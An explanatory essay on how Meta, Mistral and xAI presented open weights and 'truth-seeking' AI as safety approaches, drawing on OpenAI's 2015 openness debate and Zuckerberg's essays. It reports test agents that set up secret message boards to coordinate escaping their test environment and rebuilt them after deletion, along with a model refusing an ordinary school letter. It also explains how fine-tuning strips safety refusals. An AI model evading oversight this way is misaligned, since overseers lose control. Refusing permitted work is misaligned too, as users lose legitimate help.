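# Open weights and truth-seeking AI as safety claims at Meta, Mistral and xAI

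## Open weights, AI safety and the three companies

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called its weights. The company that trains a model can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access to the model, or it can publish them for anyone to download. Meta, which owns Facebook, and the French company Mistral AI, which started in 2023, have both argued that publishing the weights is safer. Elon Musk's company xAI has argued that the safest AI is one that is curious and seeks the truth.

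Each of the three companies presented its own way of building AI as the safe one. Meta's and Mistral's claims were about who should hold a model, while xAI's was about what a model should be like, so they need different kinds of evidence. The companies also disagree about how bad the worst outcome could be. Musk thinks AI could wipe out humanity. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, calls this science fiction, and Meta has tended to turn it into a question about who holds power. What did each company mean by safe, and was it right?

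### Weights and what people can do with them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token in a text into a list of numbers and passes those lists through many layers of arithmetic, in which the weights set how much each number counts. The result is a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights slightly, a great many times, to improve the predictions. The weights contain whatever the model has learned, so anyone who has them can run the model with a fairly short program that does the arithmetic.

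Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced the company's first widely known language model, which came in four versions, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta trained the two largest on 1.4 trillion tokens. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the largest version takes up about 130 gigabytes and the smallest about 14. Training needed a large cluster of specialised chips, but even the largest version fits on an ordinary hard drive. On the day of the release, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) highlighted a claim by Meta's researchers that the 13-billion version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model ten times its size, on most benchmarks and could run on a single graphics processor.

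Most people use AI through a closed model, which outsiders can reach only through its owner's service. Their questions go to the owner's computers, and the owner can keep records of them, change the model overnight or close a user's account. A person who has downloaded a model's weights can run it on a private machine, where nobody else can see the questions or switch the model off.

Anyone with the weights can also inspect the model. Researchers can record the numbers inside each layer while the model produces an answer, or alter some of them and see what changes, whereas a customer of a closed service sees only the answer. Working out what a model's billions of weights do is still a research field of its own. Meta made the case for access in its LLaMA announcement, arguing that researchers had made slower progress on known faults such as bias, toxic language and misinformation because few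 of them had full access to large models.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights so that it behaves more like those examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts. Some owners of closed models also sell fine-tuning, but they run the training themselves and can inspect the examples or refuse the customer.

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, which are themselves learned in training. OpenAI (2022), introducing ChatGPT, described how it had trained the chatbot to decline inappropriate requests, among other things. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative answers by quality. OpenAI trained a second model on those rankings and used its scores to adjust the chatbot's weights over several rounds. It also ran a separate filter,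 the Moderation API, to warn about or block some kinds of unsafe content. Someone who downloads a model can get past both protections, because more training can undo the refusals and an outside filter works only if the person running the model chooses to use it. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that neither protection was complete even in its own service.

The Centre for Future Generations describes the cost and effort of such changes as minimal in *Beyond the binary*, its study of open-weight AI. It also cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards through small, harmless-looking fine-tuning, which standard tests often failed to detect. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts could therefore weaken the safeguards without knowing it.

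All of this matters more because a developer cannot take back a model after releasing its weights. Open weights have "no undo button", in the words of the think tank Centre for Future Generations, since people can copy and share the files indefinitely. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it promised regular updates to fix the faults that users found. The owner of a closed model can do that because every user depends on the owner's copy. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in an open model can publish a safer version and remove the old one from its own site, but copies on other people's machines will keep working. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it does not remove those copies. Many users like this permanence because a business that has built a product on downloaded weights keeps them if the supplier raises its prices or shuts down. The Centre concludes that developers should open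 a model only when there is credible evidence that they can deal with the risks beforehand.

### Open weights and open source AI

A model has open weights when its developer lets the public download them. The developer may still withhold the training data and training code, and may attach a licence with restrictions.

Open source is an older term from software. Source code is the text that programmers write, and a packaged program is hard to read without it. People who have the source code can see how the program works, change it and rebuild it. Model weights are closer to the packaged program. People can run and alter them, but cannot tell from them how the developer made the model or what data it was trained on. Open source AI, in the strict sense, therefore means releasing everything that others need to study, change and rebuild a model, including the training code, a free licence, and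 the training data or at least a thorough account of it. People who work on the definition disagree about whether developers must release the data itself. Companies often say "open source" when they mean open weights alone.

A researcher who has a model's weights but not its training data can test whether the model will help with a dangerous task, but cannot easily find out whether the developer left instructions for that task in the data, or whether somebody planted material there to make the model misbehave later. The argument that openness makes AI safer because outsiders can examine it is therefore stronger for open source AI than for open weights.

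Meta's first LLaMA fit neither description. Meta wrote that it was "publicly releasing" the model, but the licence allowed only noncommercial research, and Meta granted access case by case.

Open-weight models also vary widely in size. According to the Centre for Future Generations, Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish them, holds more than 200,000 models that generate text, and some of the ten most downloaded in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. Almost nobody objects to the small ones. The argument is about frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, and about open models that come close to them. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If the gap is only months, an ability that appears in a closed model will probably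 soon be available in a model anyone can download, however carefully the closed model's owner guards it.

### Four meanings of safety

People in the field use "AI safety" for several different aims, and the three companies did not pick the same ones.

Preventing misuse means stopping people from deliberately doing harm with an AI system. The usual examples are serious, such as help with creating a new pathogen or with automated cyberattacks, though fraud and harassment count too. In February 2023, Meta gave preventing misuse as a reason for limiting access to LLaMA. The owner of a closed model can deal with some misuse by watching for suspicious requests and banning the people who make them.

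Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and that they cannot readily stop, and it can happen without a criminal being involved. In a post of 5 July 2023, quoted for Fortune by Shin (2023) in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*, OpenAI researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike wrote that nobody yet had a way to steer or control a potentially superintelligent AI, meaning one that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. They added that "Humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us." Alignment, the usual name for work on this problem, aims to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intended.

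A third worry is that AI will do exactly what its owner wants, and that the owner will have too much power. A single company or government with far better AI than anyone else might escape all the usual checks, including competitors, courts and voters. Musk said in July 2023 that a "unipolar" future, with one company monopolising AI, would be undesirable. Mistral describes its founders on its website as wanting to return control to users. On this view, one company's exclusive control of a powerful model is part of the danger, even though it also keeps the model away from criminals.

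Safety can also mean reliable and truthful output, which is the most everyday of the four meanings. OpenAI warned in its launch post that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". It said this was hard to fix, partly because the reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and partly because training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly. A model is accurate if what it says is true, and honest if it says what it holds to be true. A model can therefore be honest but inaccurate if it repeats a falsehood it picked up in training.

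These aims can conflict. Correct instructions for making a pathogen are truthful, but they also help people misuse AI. Releasing weights widely makes it harder for anyone to keep a monopoly on AI, but it also makes it harder to stop criminals from using it. A company may therefore be right that its approach reduces one danger and still have no answer to another, and a claim to be "safe" is hard to test until someone specifies the danger.

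Existential risk can fall under more than one of these categories. The term means a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future, whatever the cause. A terrorist with an engineered virus or an AI system that escaped control could bring about such a catastrophe. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself impossible to remove would meet the second part of the definition, even if everyone survived. Much of the public argument has been about extinction alone.

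### How the companies entered the field

OpenAI, which Musk helped to found in 2015, launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free service built on a closed model. Willison (2023) quoted an account in which some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, with the highest guess at 100,000. Within five days, OpenAI's president announced that it had a million users.

Meta announced LLaMA less than three months later, on 24 February 2023. In the announcement, it said it wanted researchers without huge computing resources to be able to study large models, and it did not mention keeping power from a few companies.

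Alarm about the technology grew over the same months. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 27,000 people had signed it by early May. The Decoder, a technology news site, listed Musk among the signatories, along with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

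Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April. The company later said they had watched large technology firms close off their work during 2022 and wanted a European company that would make frontier AI open to all. Mistral's first employee started on 5 June, and the company gives 27 September as the date of its first model, which had 7 billion weights.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a much shorter text than the March letter, a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI research, as well as the heads of two leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

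In a talk of nearly two hours on Twitter in July, which Shin reported, Musk said xAI would build an AI at least as smart as a human in order to understand the universe. He said the safest way to do so was to make it "maximally curious and truth-seeking". The proposed six-month pause would not yet have ended, but Musk explained that such an AI was inevitable and that spectators would have no say in how it turned out.

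xAI is no longer a separate company. SpaceX, Musk's rocket business, announced on 2 February 2026 that it had bought xAI, as Fortune (2026) reported, which brought the chatbot Grok and the social network X under the same roof as the Starlink satellites. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, covered the purchase on the day. Musk later said that xAI would cease to exist as a company of its own, according to Republic World's *Musk Says xAI Will Be Dissolved as Separate Company*, and in July it took the name SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported. That name did not last long either. After President Trump began urging people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", Musk agreed on 4 October to change it to SpaceXSI, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*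 (2026). By 22 October the company was using the new name on its own website, in SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026). Its AI products still go by the name Grok.

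## OpenAI's 2015 case for openness and why OpenAI dropped it

OpenAI's founders, including Musk, argued before Meta and Mistral did that AI is safer when many people have it. They made this case in December 2015, when they set up a nonprofit laboratory that would publish its work. Three weeks later they agreed privately that the laboratory should become less open as the technology advanced, and in 2023 one of them called the original policy a mistake. They changed course partly for safety reasons and partly because of money and competition.

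### The argument of December 2015

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December in a short post by Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, its research director. Its two chairs, Musk and Sam Altman, explained their thinking to the journalist Steven Levy that month. Two critics of the plan later quoted parts of Levy's interview: Scott Alexander in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) and Nick Bostrom in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). The founders' case had four premises:

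1. Advanced AI may be extremely dangerous. OpenAI thought that AI might eventually match people at virtually every intellectual task, and found it hard to imagine "how much it could damage society if built or used incorrectly".
2. The worst case is that only one person or organisation has it. Altman wanted AI to be available to everyone, and feared "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human".
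3. If many people have AI, they can check the few who abuse it. Musk told Levy that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".
4. A nonprofit can afford to share its work, because it has no shareholders who expect a return.

The founders concluded that a nonprofit should be among the leaders in AI and should share what it learned. OpenAI promised that it would encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. It did not mention model weights. Without them, someone who reads a paper still needs data, chips and skill to build the system it describes.

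Altman had explained why anyone worried about AI should build it in an email to Musk that May, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He thought that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers, told Shelly Fan for *Inside OpenAI* (2015) that OpenAI was a nonprofit mainly because of incentives. If AI became dangerous, he did not want a large company to have a big lead or a monopoly, because what was good for the company might not be good for humanity. Google and Facebook published some research, but he thought they had no strong reason to share the rest. He also said that OpenAI was not yet working on AI safety. It had no method of its own for keeping an AI system under control, so its claim to be the safer laboratory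 depended at first on who would hold the technology.

Levy asked the two chairs whether they would be empowering "Dr. Evil" if he used OpenAI's work. Musk called it an excellent question that they had debated quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good and together they contain the bad ones, and he expected a great many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He thought it would be much worse if Dr. Evil got hold of the only powerful AI, with nothing to counteract it. Altman also argued that secrecy had rarely kept a technology safe, though he admitted that he was still not completely certain after many hours of debate with Musk.

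In ordinary life, a violent person usually faces others of about the same strength, who can step in before much harm is done. The comparison works for AI only if the defenders' AIs are about as capable as the attacker's and quick enough to prevent the damage, and if everyone involved can control the AI they hold. Altman offered no evidence on these points in his reply.

But the founders did not intend to release everything. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk that five people, including the two of them, should govern the technology and keep discussing "what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk agreed. In November, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Karpathy publicly told Fan that OpenAI shared by default but had no obligation to share everything, and that its name was in that sense "a misnomer".

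The launch post exists in two wordings. In the version that the Future of Life Institute reprinted on launch day, *OpenAI Announced* (2015), Brockman and Sutskever wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's site has "as possible", without "safely". Alexander quoted the shorter wording six days after the launch, so it is probably not a recent edit.

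### Alexander's objection

Alexander, a blogger who had written about AI risk before, published his reply on 17 December. He asked readers to imagine thinkers in the 1920s who were so afraid of one country monopolising the atomic bomb that they designed one anyone could make from car parts and sent the instructions to every household. No country could monopolise this bomb, but a mistake by its builder would tend to destroy half the planet, and somebody would soon make one.

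Alexander worried more about accidents than about villains like Dr. Evil. Levy and Altman had discussed who would use a superintelligent AI, but Alexander doubted that anyone could. He described a race between Dr. Good, who knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and spends years testing hers, and Dr. Amoral, who works faster because he ignores that risk. Dr. Good can win only if she has a head start, perhaps because the best researchers choose to join her. If she publishes everything she learns, Dr. Amoral can download it, skip the tests and finish first, so the most careless developer determines how fast everyone moves.

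Alexander based this on two assumptions. The first was a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from weak to far beyond human ability in perhaps a month. He argued mainly from evolution. It took about twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but only a few tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He reasoned that small changes in a brain can make a huge difference to what its owner can do. In a hard takeoff, many people would not have AIs of similar strength for long enough to balance one another.

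His other assumption was that advanced AI would be hard to control. Programs often do things their makers did not intend. Google Maps, for example, had occasionally sent drivers towards cliffs even after years of work by excellent engineers. Google could correct the program, but an AI more capable than its makers might prevent them from doing so.

Alexander conceded that OpenAI's approach made the most sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, but he thought the benefits were modest even then. People had once feared that Microsoft would use its hold on personal computers to dominate the internet, but competitors overtook it. Governments could also regulate or break up a company that became too powerful. He wanted a much better argument before anyone accepted a higher risk of extinction to reduce the risk of monopoly.

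The comparison with evolution is weak evidence about how fast engineers can improve software. Karpathy told Fan that AI research had no history of sudden breakthroughs, only fast and accelerating progress in small steps, although he too suspected that chimpanzee-level AI would soon surpass human intelligence. In the eleven years since, several competing companies have improved AI through a long series of models, without a jump from cow-level AI to superintelligence in a month. That counts against the hard takeoff Alexander described, but his worry about control does not depend on a hard takeoff, because if nobody knows how to control a very capable system, sharing it gives more people the chance to lose control of it.

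### Bostrom on openness and races

The argument over openness continued through 2016. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported that AI safety researchers disagreed, as did people outside the field, and wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrated power. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, thought the case for openness depended on what a developer shared and when.

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's assessment |
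|---|---|
| Scientific findings and source code | Mostly good in the short run, but likely to tighten the race as advanced AI approaches |
| Data | Much like code, with privacy to consider as well |
| Safety techniques | Good, as long as developers do not reveal too much else along with them |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed, since they help society prepare but may make rivals race harder |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because they can build trust between rivals |

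In the short run, sharing code and research lets more people use existing techniques at little extra cost. Bostrom expected this to do more good than harm. For the long run, he separated the control problem, which others call alignment, from the political problem of getting the people who hold AI to use it for the common good. OpenAI's 2015 argument was almost entirely about the political problem.

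Bostrom's main concern was that openness could make the control problem harder by narrowing the gap between competing developers. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in their chips and data, so more of them will be close to the leader. Suppose the leader has a working system but needs another six months to build and test its safety controls. It can take the six months if it is a year ahead, but if its rivals are only one month behind, it will lose the lead by waiting, and perhaps also its influence over what happens next.

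A close race also discourages safety measures that make an AI less useful. Bostrom gave the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a developer with a large lead could use the safe one without being overtaken. As the number of competitors grows, it becomes more likely that at least one will go ahead without proper safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree to wait.

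He accepted Musk's claim that openness would make it less likely that one developer would monopolise the benefits of AI. He was much less convinced that many AIs would keep each other in check. Developers who copy the same code may copy the same flaw, so their systems could all fail the same way. Some technologies may also favour attackers. If a harmful microorganism is cheap to engineer and very expensive to defend against, one person can do damage that everyone else together cannot prevent. Altman's answer about Dr. Evil doesn't cover that case, because it assumes that a well-meaning majority will be strong enough to stop an attacker.

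Openness might even help a small group take control, depending on what is scarce. Bostrom illustrated this with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. In it, building advanced AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds each idea at an average rate of *r* per year. Over *y* years, a lone researcher finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and a team of *n* researchers finds it with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*). If both work in secret, the team is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the lone researcher to find all *k* ideas.

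For example, if *ry* is 0.1 and the team has ten members, the team is about 7 times as likely as the lone researcher to find one idea, but about 13,000 times as likely to find five. Secrecy therefore gives large laboratories an enormous advantage. When everyone publishes the first four ideas, a small group needs to find only the last one. If chips are scarcer than ideas, however, openness favours those who already have the money to buy chips.

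Bostrom also saw safety advantages in openness. He argued that people fool themselves more easily about whether their system is safe than about whether it works, so outside critics may be especially useful on safety. Developers also have less reason to cut corners if they expect to share in the benefits of AI even if they lose the race. Still, he tentatively concluded that a tighter race was an important disadvantage of sharing code and science late in development.

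A laboratory might try to get the benefits of openness early and avoid the dangers later by publishing at first and closing as advanced AI approaches. Bostrom pointed out that if a developer can reverse its openness at any time, nobody can rely on that openness as a promise to share advanced AI. Rivals and a public worried about monopoly would have to trust the laboratory to distribute the benefits in some other way. OpenAI's leaders had already chosen this plan in private.

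### The email of January 2016

On 2 January 2016, an unnamed correspondent sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and warned him that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Sutskever replied within an hour and summarised the problem without disputing it. He wrote that if there is a hard takeoff and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build unsafe AI.

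Sutskever answered that, as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

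The email gives a safety reason for closing later and a competitive reason for staying open in the meantime. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, and OpenAI was trying to hire people whom Google could pay far more. Three days before the launch, Musk had told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". But the founders apparently also believed in spreading the benefits of AI widely. Months earlier, Altman had told Musk in private that the "distributed version of the future" seemed the safest.

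OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued it, alleging that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (quoted in Fortune, 2024). OpenAI argued that its mission had never implied open-sourcing artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the main text of its post, OpenAI ended its quotation of Sutskever's sentence just before the clause about recruitment.

OpenAI voiced some of its reservations outside the company. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact checker at Wired, who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He wrote that it was for now, but that in the longer term it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the answer. Brockman also wrote that he was still drawn to the idea that many agents of about equal ability could keep a bad actor in check, though he did not claim to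 have all the answers.

### Money and the Charter

The nonprofit soon ran short of money. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had realised in early 2017 that AGI would require vast amounts of computing, costing billions of dollars a year. The founders had announced commitments of $1 billion at the launch, but by OpenAI's count the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. Although the nonprofit could afford to give its research away, it did not have enough money to do research on the scale it now thought necessary.

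Some of the founders also began to think that openness was helping Google. Karpathy, who by then worked for Musk at Tesla, wrote to Musk in January 2018 that a laboratory which published its research but could not seriously compete might be making things worse, because Google could copy any advance and use it on a much larger scale. OpenAI would then be helping Google "for free". Musk passed this on to Sutskever and Brockman and commented that Karpathy was "exactly right". The argument was mainly about competition, but the founders also saw a safety problem, since they had started OpenAI partly to prevent Google from controlling advanced AI alone.

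The same danger had meanwhile appeared inside OpenAI. During talks in 2017 about turning OpenAI into a business, Musk asked for a majority of the shares and initial control. That September, Sutskever and Brockman told him in an email, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives*, that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wanted a company structure that would rule this out. Publishing research could not prevent it, because a person who controlled the company could stop publishing.

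OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It still published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It planned to share more of its work on safety, policy and standards, much as Bostrom had recommended. Musk, who had left the board in February, replied "Sounds fine" to a draft.

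In the Charter, OpenAI also addressed Bostrom's worry about races. It promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI acknowledged that it would need substantial resources, but gave only safety and security as reasons for publishing less. The emails show that its leaders were also thinking about competition.

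In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. The nonprofit kept control and would own any profit above the cap. But OpenAI now had investors with a financial interest in what it withheld. It has since changed its structure again. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI revised its mission statement six times in nine years of tax filings and removed the last references to safety in the 2025 form. OpenAI said it had changed the wording to serve the same goal of benefiting humanity.

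### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI first withheld a major language model on safety grounds in February 2019. It announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights, but released only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. A staged release lets a developer see how people use a weaker model before it releases a stronger one, which it cannot take back.

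OpenAI kept GPT-4 closed from its launch in March 2023 and did not disclose the model's size or training method. Sutskever told The Verge that month that the company had been wrong to share its work so openly. He gave competition and safety as reasons, and said that competition was more pressing at the time but that he expected safety to become more important. He had already made the safety argument in his 2016 email, and had long planned for OpenAI to share less.

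That May, Altman gave a different safety reason against openness. Fortune (2023) reported him as saying that companies with closed models could build better guardrails against disinformation, but that open-source development let users remove them. He was talking about misuse, whereas Alexander had worried about loss of control. In 2015 Altman had expected many people to restrain Dr. Evil with their own AIs, but he now relied more on the company that owned the model to do so.

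In August 2025, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, after testing how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It kept its most capable models closed. Altman still worries about a few companies or people controlling AI, as he said in a 2026 interview covered by SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands*. He wanted society to choose AI's direction, and feared that alarm about AI escaping human control could help a small group take charge of it.

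## Meta: safety through a balance of power

When Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, it argued that researchers should have access to the model, but limited who could get it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, went further in July 2024, arguing that open weights would make the world safer. By August 2026 he was treating almost every risk from AI, including the loss of human control, as a question of who holds power. He thinks AI is safest when many people have it, because they check one another. OpenAI's founders had said much the same in 2015, but Zuckerberg also tried to explain how this balance of power could last once AI systems begin to improve themselves.

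### The 2024 essay

Zuckerberg published a long defence of open models in July 2024, when Meta released a new series of Llama models. Meta called the largest one the first open-source model to reach the frontier, though its licence restricted how people could use it. Zuckerberg was open about his business motive. Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he wanted an open system in which Meta's models became the standard. Time reported that he also made a safety argument, in which he distinguished between unintentional and intentional harm.

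Unintentional harm is damage that the people running a system did not want, such as bad medical advice or an AI escaping control. Zuckerberg argued that open models are safer in this respect because more people can examine and improve them, and said open-source software had historically been more secure for this reason.

The comparison with software only partly holds, because outside scrutiny probably does more to reveal a model's faults than to remove them. A programmer who finds a security hole in open-source code can usually see which lines cause it, rewrite them and offer everyone the correction. Someone who discovers that a model gives dangerous advice cannot find the cause by reading the weights. Meta can use the discovery when it trains its next model, but the copies already on other people's machines will not change.

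Intentional harm comes from people who misuse AI, and Zuckerberg expected governments and large companies to police them with their own AI. He thought this would work as long as everyone had models of about the same generation, because the large institutions would also have more computing power. If a gang of fraudsters with ten processors and a bank with ten thousand download the same model, the bank can run a thousand times as many copies, or let each copy work on a problem for much longer. The extra processors might not help if the gang had a far better model, which is why Zuckerberg wanted good models to spread.

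Hamza Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Time that not all large actors are benevolent. An authoritarian government has more compute than its dissidents, so the same advantage would help it suppress them. Chaudhry also expected AI-powered attacks to do more damage in countries with young institutions and few resources, where defenders may not have more compute than attackers.

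Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, thought some attacks would succeed however much compute the defenders had. An attacker needs to get lucky only once, he said, and a virus can kill within days while a treatment may take years to reach people. Zuckerberg had responded to the worry about China by writing that most technology companies could not stop it from stealing their weights, so closed models would mainly keep AI from start-ups and universities. Miotti replied that releasing the weights gave hostile states for free what they would otherwise have to steal.

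### LeCun's case against extinction risk

Zuckerberg was explaining how society could contain a dangerous technology, but Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not believe that AI threatened humanity. He told the BBC that such fears were "preposterously ridiculous", according to People Matters, which contrasted him with his fellow pioneers Hinton and Bengio.

Part of LeCun's argument was that existing systems are a long way from human intelligence. In a talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that AI systems still need to learn "world models" from what they see and hear, keep a consistent memory, and plan actions to reach a goal. A world model is a mental picture of how things behave, such as the one that lets a child predict what will happen to a glass pushed off a table. LeCun thinks large language models cannot reach human-level intelligence.

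LeCun has also argued that intelligence does not imply a wish to dominate. In his view, people compete for power because evolution gave them that drive, and engineers need not build it into machines. A very capable AI would then be no more likely to want control than a less capable one. If he is right, people don't need a balance of power to protect them from AI itself, though they might still need one to protect them from each other.

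LeCun's first argument looks much weaker than it did. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. He had made the proof of this 167-year-old problem about prime numbers with the company's model Claude. The proof does not show that Claude understands the physical world in LeCun's sense, but an AI does not need that understanding to break into a computer.

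Events have also exposed a gap in the second argument. A system may get around its overseers without wanting to rule anyone, simply because they keep it from finishing its task. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing (programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps) had set up secret message boards to coordinate hacking out of the test environment. According to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the agents recreated the boards after OpenAI found and deleted them. Nothing in that account suggests that they wanted to rule anyone.

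LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025. He had spent twelve years there, five as founding director of its research laboratory FAIR and seven as chief AI scientist, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. The Decoder also reported that he later said staying had become "politically difficult". His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, trains models on video and spatial data as an alternative to language models. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that it was seeking investment at a valuation of about $3.5 billion before it had launched.

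Meta can no longer base its safety case on LeCun's view that human-level AI is far away, because Zuckerberg now expects people to be using superintelligence within a few years.

### Why Zuckerberg rejects a single benevolent AI

In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that the risks of superintelligence meant Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (reported in Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). Meta then turned to closed models for a time. A year later, Zuckerberg defended wide distribution in a Wall Street Journal op-ed (covered in the Washington Examiner, 2026, *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*). He expanded the op-ed into a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone* (Meta, 2026), which came out on 10 August, the day Meta resumed open releases.

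He thinks no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people want incompatible things and any one system would have to put some people's values ahead of others'. He therefore rejects as impossible what he calls the conventional view, that with enough time people could perfect the technology and produce one benevolent superintelligence. He adds that trusting an absolute power to look after humanity has not gone well in the past.

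This is a good argument against putting one AI in charge of the world. It is less effective against people who worry about losing control, since they mostly doubt that developers can make a superintelligent AI reliably pursue anybody's values. People who disagree about taxes or schooling can still agree that they do not want an AI to kill them or seize their governments. In Bostrom's terms, Zuckerberg's argument addresses the political problem, not the control problem.

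He therefore proposes to consider every risk in terms of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even with a bad case. If everyone had one, he expects justice to be fairer than it is today, when one side often has more money and skill. He then imagines only one person having a superintelligence for cybersecurity, who could break into almost any system. If everyone had it, he argues, people would use it to find and repair weaknesses, and every system would become more secure.

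In the courtroom, wide access is clearly better than a monopoly. But the superintelligent lawyers would balance each other because a judge hears both sides and applies rules that neither lawyer wrote. No judge decides between a hacker and a hospital, and the hospital is safe only if someone repairs its systems before the hacker gets in. Zuckerberg mentions that Hugging Face used open models to patch holes after a recent attack, so the defenders benefited in that case.

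Access would not be equal under Meta's own plan, either. The company intends to offer free versions to billions of people and to auction extra compute, so a rich litigant could buy more computing time for an AI lawyer. Most people would also use Meta's service rather than run their own model. Meta promises a private mode in which it could not read their information, but it would still own the computers that run the model.

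Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that has campaigned against Meta's business model for years, supported the essay's defence of open source and decentralization. Its policy counsel, Matt Lane, nevertheless told the Associated Press that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI designed by Meta, even if it were fully open source (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Lane wanted as much competition as possible, which a balance of power also needs.

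### Alignment with each user

Zuckerberg says that most laboratories use alignment to enforce one central set of values. He describes a leading model that refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. Meta's alternative is an agent that shares its user's goals and values rather than the company's, within certain legal and safety limits.

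This replaces the developer's goals with the user's, which addresses the complaint about the letter. The technical difficulty remains, because a developer that cannot reliably make an agent pursue the developer's goals will have the same trouble with the user's. Meta also has to decide where the legal and safety limits are, so it still chooses some values for all users.

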